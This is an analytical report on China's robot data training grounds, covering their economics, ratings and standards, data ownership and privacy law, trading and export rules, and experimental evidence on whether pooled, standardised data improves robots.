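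Suppose the site charges an average of 200 yuan an hour and spends 4 million yuan a year on staff, maintenance and electricity, in line with CAICT's "several million". If it sells all its hours, it brings in 20 million yuan a year and has 16 million left after running costs, so it recovers its investment in 3.1 years. If it sells half, it brings in 10 million and has 6 million left. The payback period more than doubles, to 8.3 years, because the running costs stay the same.

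Those running costs are probably too low for a site that uses teleoperation. If each operator produces three and a half accepted hours a day, 300 days a year, then 100,000 hours a year requires about 95 operators. Four million yuan would cover only 42,000 yuan per operator, with nothing left for repairs. CAICT cites a large-scale production cost of 275 yuan an hour, which gives a more cautious estimate. If the equipment lasts five years, it accounts for 100 yuan of that, leaving 175 yuan an hour, or 17.5 million yuan a year, in other costs.

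| Share of hours sold | 200 yuan an hour, 4 million yuan in running costs | 300 yuan an hour, 17.5 million yuan in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 8.3 years | Never |
| 25% | 50 years | Never |

In the second case, a site that records all 100,000 hours and sells half loses 2.5 million yuan a year before it recovers any of its investment. It could reduce the loss by recording only what customers order, but it would still have to pay for idle robots.

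Selling half is not a particularly pessimistic assumption. The Yizhuang site has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers in total, a sixth of what it can now produce in a year, though it also supplies the centre's own robots. 定焦One estimates that China has only a few dozen customers able to keep buying at scale, and a robot maker that builds its own site may suddenly stop buying. More data from working robots would further increase competition.

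Sites can earn money in other ways, such as testing robots, renting out equipment, training workers and hosting school visits. A site in Sichuan has supplied robot guides to a museum in Chengdu. A city may also accept a loss if the site attracts manufacturers. But the robot company employee who spoke to Yicai said some local officials have become more cautious after finding that earlier recordings were of little use. The NDRC has also warned regions not to rush blindly into robotics.

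### Ratings, shared rules and real workplaces

The draft star rating, a project of MIIT's AI committee numbered 2026-0074T-YD, would assess a site's scenes, equipment, data production, management and risk control. Of the two main types of site, a general site would have to show that it can serve several industries and kinds of robot, while a specialised one would have to show that it handles the key steps of a single industry well, from recording to use. A small site for hospital robots could therefore earn a good rating without adding scenes from other industries.

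The rating would have more influence if cities made subsidies depend on it. Cities would also have to look at how a site earned its stars, because sites could improve their rating by buying more hardware if evaluators gave too much weight to the number of scenes and robots. Many sites already have more hardware than they can pay for.

Regional networks try to make sites compatible by giving them common rules. Shanghai's "1+N" network links a main training ground with branches in Henan, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shandong and Shaanxi. The project is also a national pilot for standardisation and plans more than 80 standards on physical and virtual sites, robots and their components, and applications. Guangdong wants a provincial site to coordinate local and industry branches. AgiBot runs a private network whose partner sites follow its collection methods and send their data to Shanghai.

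A developer could combine recordings from branches of one network much more easily than from unrelated sites. But if Shanghai, Guangdong and AgiBot each write their own rules, they will create three incompatible systems instead of dozens. Shanghai alone plans about as many standards as TC609 planned for China's entire data sector in 2026. The NDA could ask local data bureaus to adopt the same basic definitions before the networks grow further. In a similar proposal, the investment manager Li Jing suggested to 吴 and 王 that national platforms handle what all sites need and regional ones serve local industries.

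On 9 June 2026, MIIT and the state-assets regulator, which supervises centrally owned companies, launched a campaign to put more than 10,000 humanoid robots into commercial use by the end of the year (Caixin, *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026*, 2026). *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) gives a second target of more than 100 high-value applications. Participating provinces must each select at least 20 workplaces and adapt them with as few changes as possible. According to the policy analysis *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, participants must also replicate solutions that work, so the campaign goes beyond demonstrations.

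The official application template, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, includes a sample entry for a factory that tests battery packs. Workers there plug in test connectors that carry several hundred volts. A robot taking over the job would have to meet these targets:

- recognise connectors, cables and their condition with at least 98 percent accuracy
- position the plug to within 0.5 millimetres and 0.5 degrees
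- complete each operation within 15 seconds
- succeed at least 99 percent of the time

The factory would deploy ten such robots by November 2026. At 15 seconds per operation, each robot could make 240 attempts an hour, so a 99 percent success rate would still allow 2.4 failures an hour per robot, or 24 across all ten. With 98 percent recognition accuracy, the robots would have to correct at least half of their recognition errors in time to reach a 99 percent success rate.

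Targets like these specify what a site's data has to achieve, unlike an order for 10,000 hours. Under the template, the organisers also count scenes from several applicants as one if their names, descriptions and requirements are very similar, so a province cannot meet its quota with 20 similar parcel-sorting scenes.

But the form has no column for the data the robots will record. Applicants list their robots, algorithms, operating systems, simulation platforms and key components, and submit the form through provincial industry departments or central state-owned companies. The NDA's local bureaus have no role in that procedure. The bureaus could still ask the factories to keep the recordings in a format that others can use, if the factories are willing and entitled to share them.

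## Ownership, privacy, sale and export of the data

A factory's right to share its recordings depends on who else has a claim to them. Suppose a laundry that washes hotel towels leases a two-armed robot, and a developer pays the laundry for permission to record there. One worker wears a head camera while folding towels and steers the robot when it gets stuck. A colleague walks through the shot, and a labelling company in another city later marks where each grasp begins and ends.

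| Party | Possible claim | Limit of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Secrecy of its working methods, and whatever its contract with the developer grants | Cannot consent on behalf of the people in the picture |
| Robot's owner or maker | Access to sensor readings under the lease | No automatic right to train on a customer's data |
| Worker with the camera | Control over personal information, and pay | Rarely has a say in later sales |
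| Colleague | Control over personal information and use of their image | May not know about the recording |
| Developer | Holding and using data it collected lawfully | Only for purposes the others accepted |
| Labelling company | Payment, and any rights its contract leaves it | May not reuse the video for its own models |

陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* that a clause such as "the data belong to party A" is not enough, and recommend separate terms for holding, accessing, using, processing, training on, passing on, selling and deleting the data. Few training grounds seem to have such detailed terms. CAICT finds the division of rights between the site, the robot owner and the collectors unclear, and warns that a site could face a legal dispute over data it has already sold.

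### Personal information and important data

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers information about any identifiable person, so it protects both people in the laundry. An employer can process some staff data without consent if it needs the data to manage its workforce under lawful workplace rules. Filming a worker so that another company can build a robot seems to go well beyond that, and the developer would normally need the worker's consent. A worker may find it hard to refuse when a supervisor hands out the cameras, which weakens the consent even if it is signed.

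Some steps require separate consent, meaning agreement to that specific step. These include passing the video to another company that will decide for itself how to use it, and processing sensitive information, which includes biometric data and anything about a child under 14. Filming in homes can involve both. According to CAICT, JD.com and a district of Suqian, a city in Jiangsu province, have set up a community where residents wear JD's head cameras while doing housework. If a neighbour's child runs through the kitchen, the resident's consent does not cover the child, so the child's parent or guardian has to agree.

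People can also withdraw consent. The company must then delete their data or, if that is technically difficult, do nothing with it except store and protect it. The law does not specify what this means for a robot model already trained on the data. Retraining the model without one worker's videos could cost far more than recording them did.

Responsibility depends on what each company does with the data. 陈, 原 and 李 explain that a cloud provider that only stores and computes on a customer's instructions is usually a contractor, while a model company that trains its own general model on the same data may be independently responsible for that training. If a robot maker and a factory together design a system to analyse employees' behaviour, they may share responsibility. The label in the contract, the location of the server and who received the data first do not decide who is responsible.

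Masking faces reduces the risk but does not necessarily exempt a recording from the law. Information counts as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person from it or reverse the anonymization. A person whose face is blurred in a video may still be identifiable from their voice, a tattoo, a name badge or the view from a living-room window.

"Important data" are a separate category that can include recordings with no people in them. China's data security rules define them as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Recordings of hotel towels being folded are unlikely to qualify, but recordings from a factory that makes military parts might. A collection from hundreds of power stations could reveal more than any single video. Companies have to identify and report their important data, but since 2024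 they have not had to submit data for an export security review as important data unless an authority has told them that the data are important or has publicly listed the category as such.

### Rights in a dataset

In December 2022 a central government policy document known as the "Data Twenty Measures" proposed dividing data property into three rights: to hold data, to process and use them, and to operate data products, for example by selling them. The laundry could hold a copy, the developer could train on it and a trading company could sell it. The NDA has since explained the three terms in more detail. 陈, 原 and 李 consider the terms useful for drafting contracts, but no substitute for checking personal information, trade secrets, intellectual property and the validity of the contract itself.

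Existing law protects parts of a dataset. Copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of material, and Chinese law gives the producer of a video recording some rights even if it has no artistic merit. Since October 2025, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has expressly forbidden companies to obtain another business's lawfully held data by fraud, coercion or breaking technical protections. A developer can use these rules against a competitor that copies towel episodes from the developer's server. The rules help much less if the laundry, the robot's owner and the developer all obtained the recording lawfully but disagree about who may sell it.

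Several provinces let companies register datasets as "data intellectual property". *Jiangsu Launches the Province-Wide "Data Intellectual Property Initiative"* (2025) reports that Jiangsu published trial registration guidelines and a selection of cases in March 2025. The province's industry department has since included registration in a pilot for building industrial datasets, according to *Data IP Registration Becomes a Pilot Program for Building High-Quality Industry Datasets* (2026).

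A registration certificate can help in court. In a 2024 dispute over speech recordings, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court accepted one as preliminary evidence that the company had a property interest in the data and had obtained them lawfully. The other side can still rebut such evidence. Neither registering the towel videos nor entering them as an asset in the company's accounts would replace the consent form that the colleague never signed.

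The developer therefore needs a contract that expressly permits training. 陈, 原 and 李 stress that a customer who lets a company operate or repair a robot has not thereby allowed it to train a general model. A training licence should cover:

- which data the developer may use, for what kind of training, where and for how long
- whether it may mix them with other customers' data
- who may sell or license the resulting model
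- whether anyone can find and delete the data, or separate their effect on the model, when the contract ends
- who answers a worker's deletion request or another company's claim

### What a standard can record

A data standard can require suppliers to answer some of these questions in the metadata, in fixed terms that software can read.

| Subject | What the metadata can state | What needs law or a contract |
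|---|---|---|
| Consent | Reference number and date of the consent form, and the purposes it covers | Whether consent was voluntary, and what happens to a trained model after withdrawal |
| Origin | Site, device and a digital fingerprint of the original file | Whether the site was entitled to allow the recording |
| Permitted uses | Training, resale, mixing with other data, countries, end date | Who can grant these permissions, and the penalty for ignoring them |
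| Masking | What the supplier hid, how, and who checked it | Whether the result is legally anonymous |

Suppose a developer has 50,000 hours of recordings from 40 sites, and two of the sites allow training but not resale. If every episode lists its permitted uses, software can remove those two sites' recordings before a sale. Otherwise someone has to read 40 contracts and work out which files each one covers. If each episode also carried a code for the worker who collected it, with the name stored elsewhere, the developer could find one worker's episodes without searching all the video.

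Buyers do not always ask for information about consent and permitted uses. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau names seven kinds of metadata in the first entry of its June list of wanted datasets, including the scene, task, operator, equipment and quality control. It does not mention consent or permitted uses, though the list is only a summary. CAICT reports that the industry has no compliance standard for embodied AI data.

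Software can also enforce some permissions. 韦, 费 and colleagues propose connecting factories through a "trusted data space", where companies share data under agreed technical controls. Each workshop would process its recordings locally and list them in a catalogue. A digital contract would specify who may use them and how, and the system would enforce those limits and log each use. This could stop a buyer from opening files after a licence expires. But as the Han Kun lawyers point out, the technology cannot supply a missing legal basis. If the worker never agreed to the recording, the system would only control access to data that the laundry should not have shared.

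### Exchanges, platforms and prices

Most robot data seem to be sold through private contracts, but public marketplaces have begun to offer them. In early 2026 Zhujing Intelligent Technology (箸境智能科技) sold a dataset through the Jiangsu data exchange to a leading AI model company in Shanghai. CAICT describes it as China's first embodied AI dataset to trade on an exchange, but gives neither the price nor the number of hours of data, so it is hard to judge from the sale what such data are worth. Exchanges in Beijing and Guiyang have also moved to list robot data.

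JD.com opened its own trading platform in April. It started with 2,000 hours of annotated recordings, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*. JD hopes to collect 10 million hours within two years. Each listing gives the data type, an identification code, the collection method, the scene, the task difficulty and the permitted uses. Stating the permitted uses before the sale should prevent some disputes, provided JD itself has the rights to those uses.

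Other companies run "data supermarkets". The robotics company Lumos (鹿明机器人) sorts its recordings from handheld grippers by scene and task and publishes its prices. Baidu's cloud business has opened a similar shop with several robot companies. General data exchanges find it harder to serve customers for this data, who want to see samples, test quality and control access.

CAICT reports that simple recordings made without a robot cost around 100 yuan an hour without special requirements. Robot recordings cost from several hundred to more than 1,000 yuan an hour, and complex tasks cost more. Prices also vary with the scene, the labels and the amount of custom work, and sellers have no common way of setting them.

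A buyer cannot tell from the hourly price alone which offer is cheaper, and must check the files to learn what share of the recordings is usable. If one supplier charges 100 yuan an hour and the buyer can use 35 percent of the recordings, each usable hour costs 286 yuan. If another charges 200 yuan an hour and 90 percent are usable, each usable hour costs 222 yuan.

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge the value of information until they have it, but by then they have obtained it without paying. A sample of towel recordings helps the buyer little if the seller picks it. The seller can instead let the buyer test a model on the full dataset on the seller's own computers and take away only the results. This protects the files, but the buyer may have to reveal its model, which is probably even more valuable.

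### Why companies keep data to themselves

Even with a common file format, companies would still have commercial reasons to keep their data private. CAICT finds that nearly every innovative embodied AI company has built its own data collection site. The companies see their procedures, workflows and rules for performing each movement as some of their most important know-how, and fear losing control of it if they share the results.

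Recordings can reveal much of what a company has learned about collecting data. From a thousand recordings of towel handling, a competitor could work out where the company puts its cameras, how operators grip the cloth and divide the task, and which mistakes are kept in the data. It could then copy the method for its own robots without training on the original files. A contract can forbid this, but the owner would have trouble proving that the competitor learned the method from the recordings.

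The metadata that another laboratory needs to use a recording, such as calibration, processing history and labelling rules, also reveal how the company produced it. A standard that requires full documentation could therefore make shared data more useful but companies less willing to share. It could reduce that conflict by separating the information every recipient needs, such as units and coordinate systems, from details that a supplier discloses only to an inspector or a paying customer.

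Recordings can also reveal the trade secrets of the businesses where they are made. A battery manufacturer may object to a video of its assembly line even if software has masked every face, though a laundry may not mind if a competitor sees how it folds towels.

Some companies do publish data. AgiBot has released its AgiBot World recordings, and JD published EgoLive in the same month it opened its trading platform. Free datasets can attract developers to a company's robots, tools and file formats, and they advertise the data it sells. But these releases do not show that a company would share its whole collection, because it can publish 1,680 hours of recordings and keep millions more.

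### Sending data abroad

In May 2026 the Tianjin branch of PaXini (帕西尼), which makes touch sensors and data gloves, exported robot data under the rules of the Tianjin free-trade zone. CAICT reports that the data contained neither personal information nor important data. PaXini also runs a 12,000-square-metre data factory in Tianjin, where collectors wear gloves that record hand positions and touch.

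Free-trade zones in China can publish "negative lists" of data that need a security assessment, a standard contract or certification before export. Companies in the zone can send other data abroad without those procedures. PaXini's export shows that a robot data company can use this route, but it was a relatively easy case because readings from a glove need not contain a face or a voice. Head-camera video from the laundry contains both, so anyone exporting it would have to anonymize it or follow the rules for personal information.

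Shijingshan's technology investment company and China Telecom's Beijing branch are developing a platform for exporting robot data legally. To handle data from many sites, the platform would need a record of where each recording came from and what its permissions allow, which the standard metadata could provide.

#### The October draft on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) says the 23 concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The main text of the official announcement does not mention robots, embodied AI or training data.

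The examples in press reports do not concern robots either. Xinhua reports that the ministries want to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The proposed bans also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

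A set of towel recordings is data rather than technology, so the proposed additions probably do not cover its sale, but they could affect what a robot company sells with it. A large robot model might fall under the entries for models, especially if its developer trained it on sensitive recordings. Software that converts human movements for a robot might count as information processing. Whether either is covered would depend on the technical limits in the announcement's annex.

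The commerce ministry has also described several exemptions that matter for robotics. The ministries do not intend to control technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but offering it through an app or a programming interface would not. "Lightweight" installation on a local device would not count either, which could exempt a small model running on a robot's own computer. Xinhua reports that companies exporting technology to take part in international standards work would get automatic licences. This could help Chinese experts who contribute to the ISO project on humanoid robot datasets.

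The comment period ended on 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement began with the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

Approval to export data does not extend to related equipment or know-how. 陈, 原 and 李 explain that China's separate rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, can apply to sensors, chips, navigation equipment, source code, model weights and even remote debugging. A robot product is not subject to these rules merely because it uses AI. If the developer sold its towel recordings to a foreign laboratory and then remotely helped the laboratory set up its sensors, it might have to check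 the data and the technical help under different laws.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user of a connected product, such as a leased robot, a right to the data that the product generates. Chinese law largely leaves this to contracts. If the laundry were in Germany, it could ask the company that holds the robot's data for the available joint and force readings, along with the metadata needed to interpret them. It could also have that company send them to a developer that the laundry chose. The robot's maker could use the non-personal readings only under a contract with the laundry.

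The laundry may not use the data to develop a competing robot, and neither may a developer who receives the data at the laundry's request. The Act's introductory text excludes content that users record, so the Act may not cover the worker's head-camera video, although it does cover the robot's joint readings. The right to have data passed to others does not normally extend to tests of products that are not yet on the market, which would exclude many prototypes at a training ground. European companies must also follow the EU's general data protection rules when they handle personal information.

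Since 12 September 2026, the EU Data Act has required manufacturers to design new connected products for the EU market so that users can easily access the data. The Act requires common, machine-readable formats but does not specify whether a gripper value of 0 means open or closed, so European robot makers need technical standards as much as Chinese robot makers do.

Stan argues that Europe regulates access to machine data but "has no programme producing it". Stan describes the German company NEURA Robotics as Europe's nearest equivalent to a Chinese training ground. NEURA plans ten robot "gyms" in Europe, the United States and China, and wants five running by the end of 2026. Stan also reports that ten months after publishing its Data Union Strategy in November 2025, the European Commission had not set up the data labs the strategy promised.

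The claim is broadly right about scale but too absolute, because Europe does put public money into robot data. The Technical University of Munich, a public institution, is building a RoboGym with NEURA to collect humanoid robot data from industrial and household tasks, as CAICT notes in its survey of foreign sites. European laboratories helped record the DROID dataset, and the EU has funded euROBIN, a network of robotics institutes that share data and software. However, Europe has nothing comparable to China's more than 70 training grounds.

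Companies and local governments built most of China's sites for recording robot data, so the sites are not a single national production programme. The EU has far fewer such sites but has gone further in giving users a legal right to their robots' data. A European laundry could demand its robot's readings from the manufacturer, but it might struggle to find a developer with enough similar recordings to combine them with.

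## Whether pooled and standardised data makes better robots

Arguments for common standards often conflate three claims: that robots improve with more data, that they improve with more varied data, and that pooling data from different robots and organisations helps once the data is standardised. A company can collect more data, or more varied data, without a national standard, so only the third claim directly supports one. That claim also has the fewest experiments supporting it.

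Most of the experiments have a similar design. Researchers first train a model on a large general collection of data, a step called pretraining. They then train it further on a few demonstrations by the robot they want to use, and count how often that robot completes a task. To find out what the large collection contributes, they change its size or content and repeat the other steps unchanged.

### More data

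Zheng and colleagues pretrained versions of the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video. Each version then learned five tasks on a two-armed robot with many-jointed hands, from at most 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks included rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

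The researchers also measured how well each version predicted people's hand movements in videos it had not seen. The error L fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the error would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data. The formula still gives zero error at about 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before then. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the zero point could be anywhere from under 1 million to about 18 million hours. The formula therefore cannot confirm the shortage estimate of 12.7 million hours.

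*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* controlled the comparison more tightly. It tested 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video while keeping the robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations the same. Smaller sets of video were repeated more often during training. The real robot's success rate across four tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with each increase in video. Longer training cannot explain this, but greater variety might, since a larger collection usually contains more rooms, objects and tasks.

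*Open-HumanWAM* extended the range to 50,000 hours and tested a simulated two-armed robot on 50 tasks. In the better of two versions of the model, extra video made almost no difference when the scene looked the same as in the demonstrations. The robot succeeded 87.9 percent of the time without any human video and between 87.4 and 89.0 percent with it. The benefit appeared when the surroundings changed:

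| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The last 45,000 hours added about 11 points in each column. At CAICT's price of 100 yuan an hour, they would cost 4.5 million yuan before processing. The gain on real robots was similar. When the team added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, average success on 20 tasks without any new demonstrations rose from 20.0 to 30.5 percent, which means the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

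The American company Generalist has worked with much larger collections. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of the company's own recordings. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, so it could collect as much data in about six hours as 13 institutions collected in a year for DROID. Prediction errors fell steadily as the data grew, and success rates on real robots rose. However, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Beyond a certain point, more data helps only developers who can also run a larger model.

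Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, trained on half a million hours of data. The company reports an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the results for the three tasks it reports separately: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is good evidence that pretraining helps. The rise from 64 to 99 percent is weaker evidence that more data helps, because the company also increased its computing power and changed its training methods.

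### More varied data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) was an early attempt to separate the effect of the variety of data from that of its quantity. It found that a robot's performance with new objects and in new places improved as a power law with the number of objects and places in its training data. In a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies the other by a constant factor. When the researchers added demonstrations but kept the objects and places the same, they found no clear power law.

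Researchers predicted that a robot would need training data from 1,191 combinations of place and object to score 0.99 out of 1 at positioning a computer mouse in new surroundings. The prediction extrapolates from only six data points, so the exact number is unreliable. The general finding, that varied places and objects help more than repetition, has held up better. It suggests that a site that has already recorded the same towel being folded on the same table many times should move to another room.

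*Open-HumanWAM* tested the idea on a larger scale, with two series of collections drawn from the same 5,000 hours of video. In one series, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. In the other, even the 100-hour collection covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Success rose faster in the series where variety grew too. In tests with new backgrounds, it rose by 4.73 percentage points more for every tenfold increase in hours.

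*Open-HumanWAM* presents this as a reason to increase variety and hours together. But both series end at the same 5,000-hour collection, so the steeper line mainly reflects a lower starting point. If the two fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the gap at 100 hours is

4.73 × log₁₀(5,000 / 100) ≈ 8 percentage points

A developer limited to 100 hours would therefore gain about 8 points by spreading them over thousands of tasks and scenes. This is probably the more useful result for a small training ground with a fixed budget.

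Generalist also concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume, after comparing eight pretraining collections from several suppliers. The published figures support this only weakly, because the best and worst collections differ by less than 5 percent in prediction error on tasks requiring dexterity, and the company does not give the collections' sizes. Mixing data can increase prediction error even when it all comes from one supplier. When Generalist combined two kinds of recordings from the same supplier, the error on the dexterity tasks was about 3 percent higher than with either kind alone, although the combination did better on a second measure.

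A standard contributes to variety only indirectly, because someone still has to record the different scenes. If every episode describes the room, the objects and their starting positions, a buyer can count the different scenes in a collection before paying for it.

### Data from different robots and organisations

The best-known pooled collection is Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, according to Liu and colleagues. Later developers have used it selectively. The Qwen team, for example, kept only three parts of it, about 600 hours, for the model described in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*.

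The team pooled about 11,400 hours from open robot datasets, 1,900 hours of human video and 24,800 hours of synthetic robot recordings made from that video. In a simulated scene matching the demonstrations, the model pretrained on this data succeeded 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for a version without the pretraining. When the background, lighting, clutter and table height all changed, the pretrained model succeeded 62.6 percent of the time and the other version 22.6 percent. Pooled data can evidently be very valuable, and a developer who tests only in familiar scenes would miss the benefit. But nearly two-thirds of the hours were synthetic, and the team had cleaned and aligned the data beforehand, so the comparison does not show what the other organisations' robot recordings contributed on their own.

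Lyu and colleagues kept poor recordings and labelled them. Their collection of more than 30,000 hours includes about 8,000 hours from real robots, 8,600 from simulation and 17,200 from people. The label determines what their model, LDA-1B, learns from each recording. Good recordings train it to choose actions, clumsy ones train it only to predict how a scene changes after an action, and videos without action data train it to predict what the scene will look like next. When the researchers trained a version only to copy actions, adding lower-quality data eventually made its predictions worse, but the full model kept improving up to 30,000 hours of data.

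They also tested the final training stage on a real robot. For putting a pen in a box, they had 63 good demonstrations and 37 clumsy ones, and for removing a lid, 66 and 34:

| Model and task | Good demonstrations only | Good and clumsy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pen | 60% | 40% |
| LDA-1B, pen | 70% | 80% |
| π0.5, lid | 50% | 40% |
| LDA-1B, lid | 50% | 60% |

Every score is a multiple of ten. If each comes from ten trials, LDA-1B gained only one extra success per task. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions, which is more persuasive than the size of either change. This suggests that clumsy recordings are useful when the training method can treat them separately, which supports labelling them instead of deleting them. The experiments do not show how much the common format or the aligned coordinates helped, because the researchers did not report training the same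 model on the unconverted recordings.

In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) standardised their equipment before recording any data. They built about 100 identical handheld grippers and fitted the same gripper and camera to their robot arms. Trained without any robot recordings, their model could pick up objects, wipe tables and press buttons in unfamiliar rooms, though they acknowledge that its success rate was not high. They ran 256 trials in most experiments and 1,000 in one, far more than is usual in the field.

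After further training, RDT2 folded clothes successfully in 77 percent of trials, against 36 percent for π0.5. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the matched equipment alone. The main experiments did not include an arm with a different gripper or camera, so they do not show how much the match matters. The method also requires everyone to use the same gripper, which companies that make their own are unlikely to accept.

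### What uniform data adds

To isolate the effect of uniformity, researchers have to train on the same recordings with and without it. *Open-HumanWAM* comes closest to this. It compares two models trained on 1,000 hours of human video from four datasets, with the same clips, captions and training schedule. The first model used the hand positions as each dataset supplied them. For the second, the researchers converted every position to the camera's point of view and gave all wrists the same axes.

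| Simulated test | Original conventions | Common conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| New backgrounds | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Everything changed | 18.0% | 26.4% |

These gains are large compared with the effect of collecting more. In the simpler version of the team's model, which this test appears to have used, a tenfold increase in hours added about 15.9 points with new backgrounds and 10.2 with everything changed. By that measure, the common conventions were worth roughly as much as multiplying the data by

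10^(9.0 / 15.9) ≈ 3.7 and 10^(8.4 / 10.2) ≈ 6.7

The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different mixtures of video. Still, a developer with 1,000 hours of badly matched data should probably fix the coordinates before paying for another 3,000 hours.

Unconverted data helped less in this experiment, but the model trained on it still did better in all three tests than one trained without any human video. This counts against the Qwen team's strong claim that alignment is a prerequisite for benefiting from more data and that incompatible recordings interfere with each other.

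The effect was much larger when the Qwen team combined data from two types of real robot. It trained its model on 6,000 demonstrations from one type and 130 from another, then tested the second type on four tasks for which that type had no demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 22 of 40 trials with a common description of movements, in 5 when the team removed the common description of hand movements, and in 3 when the numbers in each action no longer had the same meaning for both robots. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but the team changed how its model represents actions, not how anyone had recorded the data.

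A second Qwen test showed limits to this approach. The team trained the model on one robot and tried it on three others in simulation. Average success was 14.5 percent when the model controlled joint angles and 23.9 percent when it controlled hand movements relative to the camera. On a Franka arm, whose joints and reach differ most from the original robot's, even the better method succeeded only 5.9 percent of the time. For π0.5, the same switch lowered the average from 9.2 to 7.5 percent, so a convention that helps one model may not help another.

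The labels in robot data can matter as much as the coordinates. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) compared two ways of using other robots' recordings for two pick-and-place tasks. One model learned from the recorded actions, and the other learned only from annotations that describe behaviour in terms shared by different robots. After further training on the target robot, the model trained on annotations did 11 percent better. This result may depend on how similar the robots are, according to the paper.

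*Open-HumanWAM* also tested the value of recording hand movements along with video. A model trained on video alone succeeded 13.0 percent of the time with new backgrounds. A model trained with recorded hand movements for about half of the video succeeded 34.8 percent of the time at the same point in training. A rule on which measurements a recording must include could therefore matter more than a rule on how to store them.

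These are the best arguments for uniform data, but they are not yet tests of a standard, because in each case the researchers made the data uniform themselves after other people had recorded it. For one of the four video datasets, the *Open-HumanWAM* team had to work out the direction of the wrist axes by comparing them with the hands in the video. A standard would have saved that work, but it would not necessarily have produced a better robot than the team's own conversion did, except where missing information makes conversion impossible.

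With so many training grounds, China could fairly easily test the standard's effect directly. Several sites could record the same tasks, with half the sites following YD/T 6771 and half following their own rules. A laboratory could then train identical models on the two sets of data, test them on several robots, and record how many hours its engineers spent preparing each set. None of the experiments described here did this, so the saving in engineers' time is currently a safer argument for the standard than better robots.

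### Whether standards come too early

The main argument for waiting is that developers still disagree about what data a robot needs. In 2024, large collections such as DROID consisted of recordings of teleoperated robots. Generalist now pretrains its models on recordings from devices that people wear or hold, without robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* cites a study, HumanScale, in which human video led to better predictions of robot movements than the same number of hours of robot data. If this shift continues, a standard built around joint readings and motor commands would describe a shrinking share of what developers collect.

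Model designs are changing just as fast. LDA-1B uses three pictures and ten actions a second. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that produces 100 actions a second and can take in 30 seconds of video. The company changed the model's architecture several times during more than eight months of pretraining. A rule that fixed the recording rate at ten readings a second would have suited LDA-1B but been too slow for GEN-1.5.

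Even the episode, a recording of one attempt at a task, may not remain the natural unit of robot data. Generalist instead trained GEN-1.5 on randomly chosen stretches of continuous activity. The model could then copy a short new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, succeeding 59 percent of the time on average across ten tasks. After ten small adjustments based on five minutes of data per task, the rate was 83 percent. The tasks were simple, such as unzipping a pouch. If the method also works for harder tasks, developers will have less need to record thousands of episodes of the same one.

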